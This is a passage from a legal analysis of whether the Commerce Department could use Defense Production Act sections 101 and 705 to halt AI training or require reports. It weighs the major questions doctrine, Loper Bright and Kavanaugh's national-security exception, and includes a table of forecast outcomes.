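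Ward, who heads an industrial-base division at the Pentagon, thinks the DPA uses exactly the kind of broad language that the Court has recently found unclear. Courts have decided almost no cases about the act, because presidents since Truman have not used it disruptively enough to provoke many. He draws a rough scale from earlier major questions cases, which he admits is an oversimplification. On that scale, a $50 billion program might trigger the doctrine and a $500 billion program would be "staggering", a word Roberts used to describe the student-loan plan. He worries most about the delay a lawsuit would cause, whoever wins, and wants Congress to review the Pentagon's plans and rewrite any part of the act that is too imprecise to support them.

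Ward's scenario overstates the danger to the Pentagon, because putting defense contracts first is the power that section 101 states most plainly. Rozenshtein points out that Congress openly wrote the DPA to direct the economy. This weakens any major questions challenge to the law, since a judge cannot easily say that Congress hid a power to command industry in it. But the point is weaker for an order to stop work than for one that speeds up defense contracts, so Ward's arguments fit an AI halt better than the weapons orders he had in mind.

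Ward also doubts that a court would readily treat a compulsory order costing an American company billions of dollars as a matter of foreign relations or national security. He wrote this before the tariff decision, anticipating the difficulty with Kavanaugh's exception.

### Warnings about AI rules

People who want AI regulation have worried about the doctrine for years. Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* (2023), by two former Federal Communications Commission officials, compared it to a shark in the water. The article doubted that even a new agency with a 158-page statute would be safe, because nobody could say what counts as a major question, and suggested using the government's buying power instead. It also raised, ironically, the hope that the Court would use the doctrine only against Democratic policies, but three justices have since applied it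 to a Republican President's tariffs.

The fear about new legislation was probably too strong. The doctrine requires Congress to grant a power clearly, and a statute that told an agency to pause dangerous training would meet that requirement. The vagueness matters more for old laws.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines a licensing system for training and releasing advanced models, and concludes that the doctrine, with other rules of administrative law, will require Congress to pass a new statute first. It leaves open that emergency powers might allow restrictions in a true emergency. Five months later, Roberts's opinion in the tariff case made that possibility less promising, because he found no emergency exception to the doctrine. An emergency might still help the government show that it is using a statute for its purpose, but it would not clarify the word "allocate".

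### Orders too small to be major

Neither the pause for one model nor the reporting requirement obviously involves a major question. The Court's leading cases involved tens of millions of people or costs of billions of dollars or more.

A company ordered to pause a single training run would argue that the judge should consider the full power Commerce claims, rather than just the one order. If "allocate" lets Commerce stop one training run because it is dangerous, Commerce could use the same word to stop them all. The eviction opinion offers some support, because the justices considered what else the CDC could do under its reading of the statute, but the order in that case was itself vast. Kavanaugh describes a major questions case as one where the executive exercises a specific power of major significance, which suggests that a small order would not qualify. The courts have not settled this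 question, and the answer could determine whether the government can begin with a narrow order and widen it later.

### The three orders compared

Kavanaugh also writes that the doctrine makes a difference only where the government would otherwise win, which is the best argument against overstating its importance. If the statute does not cover the order on an ordinary reading, the company wins before the doctrine comes up. Since Loper Bright, judges make that reading without deferring to the agency, so they will reach the doctrine less often than they would have under Chevron.

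The table below compares the results, assuming that a general halt is a major question and the two smaller orders are not. It also assumes that Commerce issues each order after a real incident, gives adequate reasons, and has already revised its allocation rules to cover dangers as well as shortages. Finally, it assumes that Commerce relies on section 101 of the DPA to stop training and on section 705 to require reports. The forecasts are for a final ruling, not an early decision on whether to suspend the order.

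| Order | Chevron without the doctrine | Chevron with the doctrine | Loper Bright without the doctrine | Loper Bright with the doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90-day halt for all companies | Government probably wins | Company wins | Company probably wins | Company wins |
| Pause for one model | Government probably wins | Government probably wins | Company probably wins | Company probably wins |
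| Reports on large training runs | Government wins | Government wins | Government wins | Government wins |

The government would have a good chance of defending the general halt only under Chevron and without the major questions doctrine. A court would then have found "allocate" unclear and asked whether Commerce's reading was permissible, and a reading that allows an order to stop production probably is. Either the doctrine or Loper Bright is enough to defeat the halt. The doctrine requires clear authorization, which an unclear word does not provide. Under Loper Bright, the court would use the best reading of "allocate", which is probably to assign resources to someone. The thesis is right for the general halt because the doctrine came first, and the government had already lost most of its chance of defending that order by the time the Court overruled Chevron in 2024.

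Unlike in the larger case, Loper Bright matters more than the major questions doctrine for a targeted order, such as a pause for one model. The doctrine would not affect the outcome, because the order is not major. But the government would probably have won under Chevron, and now the company probably would. The judge would still have to decide what "allocate" means, and its meaning does not depend on how many companies have to stop.

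Neither change affects the reporting requirement, because section 705 expressly lets the President require reports.

The forecasts under Loper Bright depend on a narrow reading of "allocate". A judge who read it as broadly as Judge Katsas read "manipulate" in the Anthropic case would find that section 101 covers both the general halt and the single pause. The discretion exception would then leave their length and scope largely to Commerce. The government would win both cases unless the court applied the major questions doctrine, which would defeat the general halt but not the pause.

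That is also when Kavanaugh's exception would matter most. If a foreign government were behind the attack and a majority of the justices accepted his view, the Court would not apply the major questions doctrine to the general halt, and could uphold it by reading "allocate" broadly.
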